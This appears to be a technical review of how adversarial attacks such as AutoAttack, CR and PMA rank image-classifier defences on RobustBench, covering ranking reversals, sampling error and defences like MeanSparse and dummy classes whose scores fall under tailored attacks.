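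Some of the attack programs contained mistakes. An indexing error made one version of DeepFool fail during batch processing, and two other attacks crashed under certain conditions. Some versions of FAB computed two gradients in separate backward passes when one pass would have been enough.

These differences are much larger than those between good attacks. They don't necessarily distort RobustBench's ranking, because the maintainers run the same AutoAttack code on every model. They matter more in papers that report a new attack beating an old one by a few tenths of a point, because a different default setting in the old attack could account for the whole gain.

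No implementation averaged 100% optimality, so even the best ones missed smaller changes that others found. Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can improve an evaluation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does this with ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image.

### How tight the scores now appear

CR and the set of 17 attacks built around PMA are useful to compare because two research groups designed and tested them separately. Ten CIFAR-10 models appear in both sets of results. AutoAttack has two columns because each group reports its own figures.

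| Model | AutoAttack, with CR | CR | AutoAttack, with PMA | PMA and 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 70.99% | 71.10% | 71.00% |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 70.56% | 70.70% | 70.56% |
| Cui 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 67.55% | 67.75% | 67.57% |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.21% | 67.31% | 67.20% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.58% | 66.51% | 66.59% | 66.52% |
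| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.11% | 66.08% | 66.14% | 66.04% |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.88% | 65.74% | 65.89% | 65.82% |
| Huang 2022, WideResNet-A4 | 65.79% | 65.71% | 65.78% | 65.68% |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-106-16 | 64.64% | 64.47% | 64.68% | 64.52% |
| Bai 2023, mixed classifier | 68.06% | 67.35% | 68.06% | 67.07% |

On the nine ordinary models, the scores from CR and the 17 attacks never differ by more than 0.08 points, and both are 0.03 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's. This is good evidence that AutoAttack's scores for such models are only about 0.1 points above the lowest that the best current attacks can reach. On the mixed classifier, CR's score is 0.28 points higher than that of the 17 attacks, so CR alone would have overestimated the model's robustness by at least that much.

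The agreement on the nine ordinary models doesn't prove that their scores are close to the true values, because the two groups' attacks work in similar ways. They step in the direction of the gradient's sign, shrink the steps as they go and mostly target the highest-scoring wrong classes. If the gradients around the original image led away from an adversarial example, the attacks would probably all miss it.

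CR and AutoAttack broke nearly the same images on the WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues. CR broke roughly 2,520 correctly classified images, including 15 that AutoAttack missed, and AutoAttack broke 5 that CR missed. If the two attacks missed images independently, we would expect both to miss 0.03 vulnerable images. That estimate would be too low if they tend to miss the same images, so their agreement could be misleading.

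But the two attacks' misses are not independent. The test with 100 seeds showed that some images are much harder to break than others, and an image that is hard for one gradient attack is likely to be hard for another. The number of images that both missed could therefore be far larger than 0.03, and it cannot be estimated from the overlap alone.

Similar attacks have produced similar scores that were far too high. PGD and the attack that tried every target class with the plain margin loss both overestimated the adversarial-interpolation network's robustness by at least 29 points. Six years of testing with increasingly varied attacks have found no error close to that size for ordinary adversarially trained models, so one is unlikely.

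## Which models change places, and whether the change is meaningful

A leaderboard's ranking would still be right if every score were 0.1 points too high. Models change places only when an attack has missed more adversarial examples on one model than on another. The ten CIFAR-10 models that Xie and colleagues tested include one clear case, the mixed classifier by Bai and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the model's place among the ten in brackets.

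| Model | PGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack | PMA and 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai 2023, mixed classifier | 74.96 (1) | 68.06 (3) | 67.07 (5) |
| Peng 2023, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 73.98 (2) | 71.10 (1) | 71.00 (1) |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.60 (3) | 70.70 (2) | 70.56 (2) |
| Cui 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.65 (4) | 67.75 (4) | 67.57 (3) |
| Wang 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.31 (5) | 67.31 (5) | 67.20 (4) |
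| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 69.56 (6) | 66.59 (6) | 66.52 (6) |
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 68.63 (7) | 66.14 (7) | 66.04 (7) |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 68.20 (8) | 65.89 (8) | 65.82 (8) |
| Huang 2022, WideResNet-A4 | 67.93 (9) | 65.78 (9) | 65.68 (9) |
| Rebuffi 2021, WideResNet-106-16 | 67.64 (10) | 64.68 (10) | 64.52 (10) |

The mixed classifier falls from first to third to fifth as the attacks get stronger. The other nine models keep the same relative order in all three columns, even though cross-entropy PGD overstates their robustness by 2 to 3 points.

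### When two models change places

Suppose model P scores higher than model Q under a weak attack. Let *s* be each model's score under that attack and *g* the number of points it loses under a stronger one. The models change places exactly when

$$g_P - g_Q > s_P - s_Q$$

that is, when the losses differ by more than the original distance between the scores.

The mixed classifier leads Peng's model by 0.98 points under cross-entropy PGD but trails it by 3.04 under AutoAttack, because it loses 6.90 points between the two attacks and Peng's model loses 2.88. Going from AutoAttack to the 17 attacks, the mixed classifier loses another 0.99 points and Cui's model loses 0.18, so a 0.31-point lead over Cui's model becomes a 0.50-point deficit. The mixed classifier also drops behind Wang's smaller model, but stays ahead of Rebuffi's WideResNet-70-16, which was 1.47 points behind it under AutoAttack.

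The nine ordinary models lose between 2.15 and 3.00 points when AutoAttack replaces cross-entropy PGD. These losses are large but similar, and they differ too little to reverse the order of any two neighbouring models.

### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the same one first. If *C* pairs agree, *D* pairs are reversed and there are no ties among *n* models, then

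$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Ten models form 45 pairs. The rankings under AutoAttack and under the 17 attacks differ on two of these pairs, the mixed classifier with Cui's model and the mixed classifier with Wang's smaller model, so τ = (43 − 2)/45 = 0.911.

The next table compares four attacks with the full set of 17 on the same ten models. All three PGD attacks take 100 steps.

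| Attack | Average score | Pairs reversed | τ | Reversed among the nine ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 70.55% | 4 of 45 | 0.822 | 0 of 36 |
| PGD with DLR | 68.64% | 5 of 45 | 0.778 | 3 of 36 |
| PGD with probability margin | 68.26% | 2 of 45 | 0.911 | 0 of 36 |
| AutoAttack | 67.40% | 2 of 45 | 0.911 | 0 of 36 |

The second row shows that a stronger attack can rank models less accurately than a weaker one if its errors vary more between models. PGD with DLR gives a lower score than cross-entropy PGD on all ten models, yet it ranks them slightly worse. Relative to AutoAttack, it overstates the robustness of eight of the nine ordinary models by 0.9 to 1.4 points, but that of Gowal's 2021 model by 2.35 points, which lifts that model above two others that are more robust under AutoAttack.

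τ has its own limits. It counts a reversal between near-ties the same as a reversal of several points, and it gives the top of the table no more weight than the bottom. It also rises when a list includes many models whose scores are far apart, because no plausible attack could reverse them.

Xie and colleagues also tested eight CIFAR-100 models and 11 ImageNet models. Their recommended combination, PMA with targeted APGD, ranks the models in the same order as AutoAttack on all three datasets. All the reversals come from replacing cross-entropy PGD with AutoAttack.

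| Dataset | Models | Pairs | Reversed from cross-entropy PGD to AutoAttack | τ | Reversed from AutoAttack to PMA with targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45 | 2 | 0.911 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28 | 2 | 0.857 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 55 | 1 | 0.964 | 0 |

On ImageNet, the two models that change places are at the bottom of the list. Under cross-entropy PGD, a small ConvNeXt-T leads a wide residual network, RaWideResNet-101-2, by 51.20% to 51.02%. Under AutoAttack, the ConvNeXt-T's accuracy is 3.60 points lower and the wide network's is 2.06 points lower, so the wide network ranks higher by 1.36 points.

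The ImageNet mixed classifier loses 9.24 points, far more than either, but keeps first place. It had led the second-place Swin-L by 8.08 points, and the Swin-L also loses 2.21, so the mixed classifier remains 1.05 points ahead.

### Swaps under the Constraint Relaxation attack

Pan and colleagues report scores for 50 RobustBench models across three datasets, under AutoAttack and their Constraint Relaxation (CR) attack. Of the 550 pairs of models that share a dataset, CR reverses the AutoAttack order of three.

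| Dataset | Ahead under AutoAttack | Ahead under CR | Lead under AutoAttack | Lead under CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bai 2023, mixed classifier | Cui 2023 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rade 2021 | Gowal 2020 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | Bai 2023, mixed classifier | Debenedetti 2022 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Mixed classifiers account for two of the three reversals. In the third, one ordinary model led another by three images under AutoAttack but trails it by five under CR. None of the five ImageNet models changes places.

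Few models change places just because their scores are close. Among the 30 CIFAR-10 models, seven neighbouring pairs are less than 0.1 points apart under AutoAttack, and CR reverses only one of them. Most models lose such similar amounts of accuracy under CR that even tiny differences rarely change the order.

The leaderboard's actual order is slightly more sensitive to stronger attacks, because RobustBench sorts by best known accuracy, which includes outside evaluations. On that measure, Rade's model (62.83%) is followed by Sehwag's (62.79%) and then Gowal's (62.76%). Under CR, their accuracies are 62.66%, 62.53% and 62.71%, so Gowal's model would move from last to first of the three. An outside evaluation had lowered its score by 0.04 points and dropped it below Sehwag's, but it regains that place when all three models face the same stronger attack. Uneven testing can therefore distort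 a ranking even when every score is a valid upper bound.

GAIRAT probably loses a place as well. Its score under CR is 0.41 points below the AutoAttack score of the similar network ranked just behind it. Pan and colleagues do not report that network's score under CR, but it would have to fall by more than 0.41 points to stay behind GAIRAT, and very few models lose that much.

### What a broken image proves

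Every newly broken image is a proven failure, so the mixed classifier's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set is at most 67.07%. Its new place behind Cui's model is less certain, because that model's 67.57% is also an upper bound. The evidence still favours Cui's model, an ordinary network, because successive attacks have found very few new failures on it but have kept finding them on the mixed classifier.

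Even a proven order would apply only to these 10,000 images. People usually read a leaderboard as a guide to how models would do on other similar images, but the order could change with a different set of test images.

### Sampling error

If the test images are a random sample of *n* images, and a model's robust accuracy is *p*, then the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

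The score on a random sample falls within one standard error of the score on the whole population of images about two times in three, and within two about 19 times in 20. The standard error is 0.44 points for a CIFAR-10 model that scores 74% on 10,000 images, and 0.69 points for an ImageNet model that scores 60% on 5,000 images. Both are several times larger than the 0.1 points by which newer attacks typically lower AutoAttack's scores.

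*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tests a defence that is too slow for a full AutoAttack run, so it compares the defence with existing models on 512 random images. To check the sample, the paper compares the existing models' scores on it with their RobustBench scores, and most differ by less than 1.5 points. Chance would produce differences of about that size, since the standard error for 512 images is around 2 points. In the list of ten CIFAR-10 models above, the models ranked fifth to eighth are all within 1.5 points of each other.

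The formula treats the test set as a random sample of the images of interest, but in practice new images may be of different kinds. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between CIFAR-10 classes and is especially low for "deer" under ℓ∞ attacks. They also found that some training methods, such as MART, produce larger gaps between classes than other methods with similar overall robustness. Two models that tie on CIFAR-10 could therefore have different robust accuracy on a test set with a different mix of animals and vehicles.

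Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several variants of CIFAR-10: newly collected images, images from another source, and images with added noise or blur. Models that were more robust on the original test set were generally more robust on the variants, which gives some reassurance about broad differences between models. But the models cover a wide range of robustness, including one conventionally trained network at 0%, so the correlation could be strong even if many closely ranked models changed places.

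### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models on a leaderboard are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between them. Treating the scores as if they came from separate samples would overstate that error. For two CIFAR-10 models near 74%, it would give a standard error of about 0.62 points for the difference, and the leader's advantage of 0.61 points would look like noise.

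A paired comparison uses only the images on which the two models disagree. Let *b* be the number of images on which model P withstands the attack and Q does not, and *c* the number on which Q does and P does not. Images that both withstand, or both fail, give no information about which is better. P's lead is *b* − *c* images, and if the models were equally robust, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The lead in standard errors is then approximately

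$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value above 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

*Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) reports that modifying the ImageNet Swin-L raises its robust accuracy from 59.56% to 60.04%, a gain of 24 images out of 5,000. If the original and modified networks disagree on 40 images, the modified one is right on 32 and the original on 8, and *z* is 3.8. If they disagree on 400, the split is 212 to 188 and *z* is 1.2. The two scores alone don't show which case applies.

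RobustBench publishes totals and not the results for each image, so *b* and *c* are unknown for its models. However, a lead of *d* images is convincing (*z* ≥ 2) only if the two models disagree on at most (*d*/2)² images.

| Comparison | Lead in images | Largest number of disagreements with *z* ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Peng over mixed classifier, AutoAttack | 304 | no limit |
| CIFAR-10 leaderboard, first over second | 61 | 930 (9.3% of images) |
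| CIFAR-10, Cui over mixed classifier, 17 attacks | 50 | 625 (6.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, Wang's WideResNet-28-10 over mixed classifier, 17 attacks | 13 | 42 (0.4%) |
| ImageNet, modified Swin-L over original | 24 | 144 (2.9%) |
| ImageNet leaderboard, first over second | 6 | 9 (0.2%) |

The mixed classifier's fall from first place is meaningful by this test. Under AutoAttack it trails Peng's model by too much for chance to explain, however often the two disagree. Its later fall from third to fifth is much weaker evidence of how the models would rank on new images. For those gaps to pass the test, Cui's model could disagree with it on at most 6.3% of the test set, and Wang's smaller model on at most 0.4%, which is hard to believe of separately trained models.

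The top two models on ImageNet are effectively tied. Both are Swin-L networks, and the first leads by six images out of 5,000. That lead would be meaningful only if the two agreed on all but nine of the images, which is unlikely because they were trained with different methods. The CIFAR-10 lead is more likely to be meaningful, because the second-placed model is the same network with one operation added, and the two may well agree on more than nine tenths of the images.

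Anyone with the computing time could settle these questions. Most of the models are public, and running AutoAttack once on each model produces a list of the images it still classifies correctly. *b* and *c* can be calculated from these lists, and publishing them next to the scores would take almost no extra work.

### One Swin-L with three scores

The choice of test images seems the obvious explanation for a large discrepancy on ImageNet. RobustBench gives the Swin-L it lists as Liu 2023 a robust accuracy of 59.56%, while Xie and colleagues measured 57.26%, both using AutoAttack with ε = 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports a higher figure, 62.3%, on 1,000 random validation images.

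The model comes from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a benchmark of 55 networks. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples from three-step PGD at the same ε.

Chance can explain why the highest score, 62.3%, is above the leaderboard's figure. The standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, so the difference is only 1.6 standard errors when the leaderboard's error is included.

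The lowest score is harder to explain. Xie and colleagues do not state which ImageNet images they used, but they cannot have used RobustBench's 5,000, because every score on 5,000 images is a multiple of 0.02% and they report figures such as 76.79%. They may have used 10,000 images or the full validation set of 50,000. If both sets were random, a gap of 2.30 points would be between 2.7 and 3.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur less than once in a hundred draws.

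Other models allow a better check, since a harder set of images should lower all their scores. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) reproduce the leaderboard's figures for four of them in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. The figures for the mixed classifier come from *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, and those for the smallest network come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), which introduced that network. "Re-test" means the results of Xie and colleagues. All numbers are percentages.

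| Model | Clean, leaderboard | Clean, re-test | Robust, leaderboard | Robust, re-test | Change in robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.92 | 78.18 | 59.56 | 57.26 | −2.30 |
| MixedNUTS, mixed classifier | 81.48 | 81.10 | 58.50 | 58.31 | −0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 77.48 | 58.48 | 56.42 | −2.06 |
| Swin-B | 76.16 | 76.22 | 56.16 | 54.30 | −1.86 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.02 | 76.38 | 55.82 | 54.04 | −1.78 |
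| ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 74.10 | 73.37 | 52.42 | 49.65 | −2.77 |

Five of the six models lose between 1.8 and 2.8 points, as we would expect if the re-test images were harder. The mixed classifier's score hardly changes, which is odd because its robust half is also a Swin-L, and the two should usually fail on the same images. As a result, the Swin-L and the mixed classifier change places. The Swin-L leads by 1.06 points on the leaderboard but trails by 1.05 in the re-test.

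This swing of 2.11 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models disagree on 10% of images, the paired standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.45 points on 5,000 images and 0.32 on 10,000, or 0.55 for the two tests combined. The swing is nearly four times the combined error.

Different images probably explain part of the Swin-L's lower score, but something else must have affected the models unequally. Xie and colleagues may have resized or cropped the images in a way that suited some models less well. Alternatively, the re-test's AutoAttack may have been less effective against the mixed classifier than the leaderboard's evaluation was, which would have hidden a drop as large as the others'. The small differences between software versions would not be enough to explain the unequal effect. Running both models on RobustBench's 5,000 images with Xie and colleagues'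 code would distinguish between these explanations, but the published numbers do not.

Pan and colleagues lowered the Swin-L's score by only 0.10 points with CR on the leaderboard's images, so a stronger attack is not the reason.

These changes affect comparisons between similar models much less than they affect the scores. The Swin-L's score varies by 5 points across the three sets of images, but the model scores higher than the ConvNeXt-L on each, by 2.2, 1.08 and 0.84 points.

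### A million photographs from the web

Xie and colleagues attacked five ImageNet models on a test set of web photographs called CC1M. They built it from Conceptual Captions, a collection of about three million captioned pictures, after removing placeholders for unavailable pictures and images without content, such as icons. For each remaining image, they computed the local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic that describes how the image's neighbours are arranged in the internal representation of another network, CLIP. Unusual values tend to mark outliers, so they kept the million images whose values were closest to the median.

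In place of robust accuracy, which needs labels, Xie and colleagues measured relative robustness:

$$\text{relative robustness} = \text{share of images } x \text{ with } \arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c = \arg\max_c f(x)_c$$

where δ is the perturbation that the attack found. On labelled images this measure can never be lower than robust accuracy under the same attack. Every image that counts towards robust accuracy counts here too, and so does an image that the model gets wrong in the same way before and after the attack. A useless network that answered "goldfish" to everything would have a relative robustness of 100%.

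Under 100 steps of PMA, moving from ImageNet to CC1M lowered the five models' scores and changed their order. With a million images, the standard error is about 0.04 points, so ordinary sampling error is negligible.

Xie and colleagues estimated that AutoAttack would take several months on the full set, so they ran it on a random sample. The table compares those results with robust accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

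| Model | ImageNet, AutoAttack | CC1M sample, PGD with cross-entropy | CC1M sample, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS, mixed classifier | 58.31 | 29.46 | 16.64 |
| Swin-L | 57.26 | 20.66 | 16.30 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 56.42 | 20.26 | 16.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 55.86 | 22.76 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 54.30 | 22.24 | 16.54 |

Six of the ten pairs are in a different order on the CC1M sample than on ImageNet under AutoAttack, which gives a τ of −0.2. The Swin-L drops from second to last and the ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem rises from fourth to first.

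Most of that reshuffling is probably noise. All five scores lie within 1.28 points of each other, and four of them within 0.48. Xie and colleagues report a sample of 10,000 images, which would give each score a standard error of about 0.37 points. The sample may have been only 5,000 images, since all but one of the 45 scores they print for it are multiples of 0.02%. The standard error would then be about 0.53 points. Only the ConvStem model's score is somewhat separate from the others.

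The choice of attack affects the ranking more on the CC1M photographs than on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the same five models rank in the same order under cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack, but on the CC1M sample four of the ten pairs change order. The mixed classifier is again the extreme case, leading by 6.70 points under cross-entropy PGD but placing third under AutoAttack.

CC1M is weak evidence against the leaderboard's ranking because both its images and its measure differ from the leaderboard's. A model may score well on it by giving the same wrong answer before and after an attack. A large set of newly labelled ImageNet photographs, with AutoAttack results for each image, would be a fairer test of the ranking.

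## Defences whose scores collapse under a tailored attack

Better general attacks lower the score of an ordinary adversarially trained model by about 0.1 points. The overestimate can be much larger for models that add something to adversarial training or do not use it, ranging from about one point to more than 70 in the cases below. Adaptive attacks, each designed for one defence, revealed most of these overestimates.

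### Mixed classifiers: about one point

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, try to get the best of both by running two networks on every image and mixing their probabilities. If the accurate network gives class *i* the probability *g_i* and the robust network gives it *h_i*, the mixed classifier's logit is

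$$f_i(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)\big)$$

where α is the weight on the robust network. The logarithm turns the mixed probabilities back into logits, which standard attacks need.

Suppose an attack fools the accurate network completely, so that it gives a cat picture a probability of 1 for "dog". The mixture still answers "cat" as long as

$$h_{\text{cat}} - h_{\text{dog}} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

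With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.25. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30, the mixture gives them 0.48 and 0.44, and the attack fails. If the robust network gives them 0.52 and 0.35, the mixture gives them 0.416 and 0.48, and the attack succeeds, even though the robust network alone would have been right.

The attacker therefore has to fool one network while weakening the other, pushing both towards the same wrong class. Gradients give little help with this. In a pair of ResNet-18s that Bai and colleagues tested, the accurate network's top two probabilities differed by 0.982 on average when it classified an unaltered image correctly. A small change to the image hardly changes the probabilities of a network that certain, so most of the mixture's gradient comes from the robust network. Following that gradient doesn't solve the problem, because perturbations aimed at the robust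 network were mostly harmless to the accurate one. This probably explains why cross-entropy PGD overstated the robustness of the leaderboard's mixed classifier so much more than that of ordinary models.

In the full method, α varies from image to image. A small additional network uses the internal features of the other two to detect signs of an attack, and raises α when it finds them. Bai and colleagues expected attackers to try to lower α, so they added a term for this to their own version of AutoAttack. But they had also trained the additional network on images produced by APGD, the main component of AutoAttack, and found that it withstood the kinds of attack it was trained on. Attacks that produce different images may get past it more easily, which would be consistent with the mixed classifier's further drop of about one point under PMA and 16 other attacks.

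*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a successor, drops the additional network. It turns the accurate network's output into a hard vote, 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the rest, and stretches the robust network's logits so that its confident answers count for more. The hard vote is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there, and the developers had to build attacks that work around the zero gradient. The complete classifier still has a usable gradient through the robust network, which is enough to satisfy RobustBench's rule.

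The errors stay small because the robust network largely determines the answer. Bai and colleagues prove that if its lead exceeds (1 − α)/α under every allowed change to the image, no change in the accurate network's output can alter the answer. If α varies, the guarantee requires a lower limit on it. In the ResNet-18 pair, the robust network's median lead was 0.933 on images it still classified correctly under AutoAttack. A better attack might succeed on the minority of images where that lead is narrow.

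### MeanSparse: two to three points

The record of MeanSparse is more mixed than either its AutoAttack scores or the word "collapse" would suggest. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take a finished adversarially trained network and insert an operation before each activation function, the non-linear step that follows a layer. For each channel of features, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The operation then replaces a feature value *a* by

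$$a' = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le r\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *r* = 0.2, every value from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.5, while 0.8 stays unchanged. The idea is that values near the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. If an attack moves a feature from 0.45 to 0.6, the change has no effect because both values become 0.5.

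Within the flattened range, the gradient through the feature is zero, so a gradient attack gets no signal from it, even if a slightly larger perturbation would move the feature out of the range and change the prediction. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They try several values of *r* and keep one that raises measured robustness without much loss of ordinary accuracy. Because measured robustness can also rise when adversarial examples are only hidden from the attack, this procedure does not show whether the chosen value removes them.

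MeanSparse raised the CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and that of an ImageNet Swin-L from 59.56% to 62.12%. Amini and colleagues used a much smaller network, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, to check whether gradient masking explained such gains.

| Attack on the ResNet-18 | Without MeanSparse | *r* = 0.20 | *r* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, two losses | 49.12% | 50.37% | 51.36% |
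| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56% | 53.89% | 55.50% |
| Adaptive PGD, better of two versions | 51.56% | 53.56% | 55.26% |
| Square | 57.37% | 60.30% | 61.52% |

The adaptive attack penalises changes to features in the flattened range, which steers the search towards changes that the flattening won't suppress. It did slightly better than plain PGD but left the network with 3 to 4 points more accuracy than APGD did, so it was too weak to reveal adversarial examples that APGD had missed. The gain under Square is better evidence, since Square uses no gradients. But Square relies on the loss improving after a random change, and flattened features may slow it down too.

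RobustBench's best known scores, which on CIFAR-10 come from an adaptive attack, show that AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the two large MeanSparse models by at least 2.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.20 on ImageNet. Both models now score about 0.6 points below the networks they were built from. All these scores are upper bounds on robustness, so they don't prove that MeanSparse reduces it, but they show no benefit on either dataset.

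The Constraint Relaxation attack did not reveal this problem, since it was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on the ImageNet MeanSparse model that Pan and colleagues tested. An attack can be stronger than AutoAttack on nearly every model and still miss a weakness that takes a different kind of search to find.

### Dummy classes: 10 to 29 points

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that requiring a network to put an attacked picture of a cat in the same class as an ordinary one is too strict. Their method, DUCAT, gives a network for *K* classes 2*K* logits, pairing each real class *y* with a dummy class, *y* + *K*. During the last part of training, the target is 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat" for an unaltered cat picture, and entirely "dummy cat" for an attacked one.

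When the network is in use, a simple rule converts dummy answers back. If the largest of the 2*K* logits belongs to output *j*, the final answer is

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} j & \text{if } j \le K \\ j-K & \text{if } j > K \end{cases}$$

On CIFAR-10, adding dummy classes to a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training raised its accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 88.81% and its AutoAttack score from 46.74% to 58.61%. Wang and colleagues say that the best robust accuracy without extra data had been rising by about one point a year. The nearly 12-point gain therefore warranted a closer look.

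Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, traced the gain to AutoAttack's definition of success. AutoAttack tries to make the usual margin, $z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$, negative. The easiest wrong logit to raise is the dummy partner's, because the network has learned to send attacked images there. But the conversion rule turns that answer back into the right one. To change the final answer, an attack has to beat both partners:

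$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose an attacked cat picture gets logits of 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat", 3 for "dog" and less for everything else. Under AutoAttack's condition, the margin is 2 − 5 = −3, so the attack counts as a success. Under the corrected condition, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2, so the attack counts as a failure, and the model does still answer "cat".

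If AutoAttack had counted this picture as broken, the defence's score would have been too low rather than too high. The 58.61% makes sense only if AutoAttack searched on the raw outputs and somebody converted the resulting predictions before counting them. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' description of the attacker, who has all 2*K* logits but not the conversion rule. AutoAttack also drops an image after the first apparent success, so a picture that the first attack pushed into "dummy cat" would never reach the other three attacks, including Square.

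A tester could avoid this by merging each pair before the attack begins, using the larger of *z_i* and *z_{i+K}* as the logit for class *i*. Standard AutoAttack would then target the corrected condition without any change to its code. Yu and colleagues' comparison does not include such a run, so it does not separate the weakness of AutoAttack's search from the effect of connecting it to the wrong outputs. The wrong connection may well account for most of the error.

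Wang and colleagues defend their setup by arguing that full knowledge of a model covers its architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not a conversion that happens outside the network. RobustBench, however, assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. The pairs also need not be in order, so an attacker would have to work out which dummy belongs to which class. This gives little protection, because with ten classes an attacker would need only a few attacked images of each to see which dummy the model assigns them to. Wang and colleagues concede that repeated queries could reveal the pairs.

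They also tested whether an attacker could avoid the dummy classes by targeting another class. Accuracy was 70% under PGD with one randomly chosen target per image, compared with 65.10% under untargeted PGD. But a random target is usually hard to reach, and the attack took only ten steps, so the result is weak evidence of safety.

DAWA attacks both partners at once:

$$L = w\,L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-w)\,L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde z,\, y+K), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

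Here *z̃* denotes the logits after the rescaling that Yu and Xu introduced with their MIFPE loss, and *c* controls how sharply the attack switches between the partners. In the cat example, with *c* = 2, the weight *w* is about 0.002, so the attack focuses almost entirely on lowering "dummy cat". If "cat" then becomes the larger of the two, the focus shifts back to "cat". A longer version of DAWA takes 1,000 steps and also targets individual wrong classes.

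The table gives results for ResNet-18s, with the longer version of DAWA in the last column.

| Dataset and training method | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
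| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, the network with dummy classes turns out to be less robust than the one it was meant to improve, by 7 to 17 points. On CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, DAWA overtook AutoAttack's final result after three steps. (A figure caption in Yu and colleagues' paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for that network, which leaves a gap of about the same size.)

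In Wang and colleagues' results at ε = 32/255, standard adversarial training kept 0.39% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the version with dummy classes kept 6.74%. They took this as evidence that the method generalises to larger perturbations, but it is also one of the usual signs that an attack is failing.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere": about 50 points

Defences with dummy classes still start from adversarial training, but "Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, can work without it. The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and stacks them as the input to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines these sets.

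CrossMax works on a table with one row per layer and one column per class. It subtracts each row's largest value from that row, then each column's largest value from that column, and takes the third-highest value left in each column as the logit for that class. This is meant to stop any single layer from dominating the answer. But a tiny change to the image can alter which layer supplies the logit, so the direction a gradient attack follows at one step may be useless at the next.

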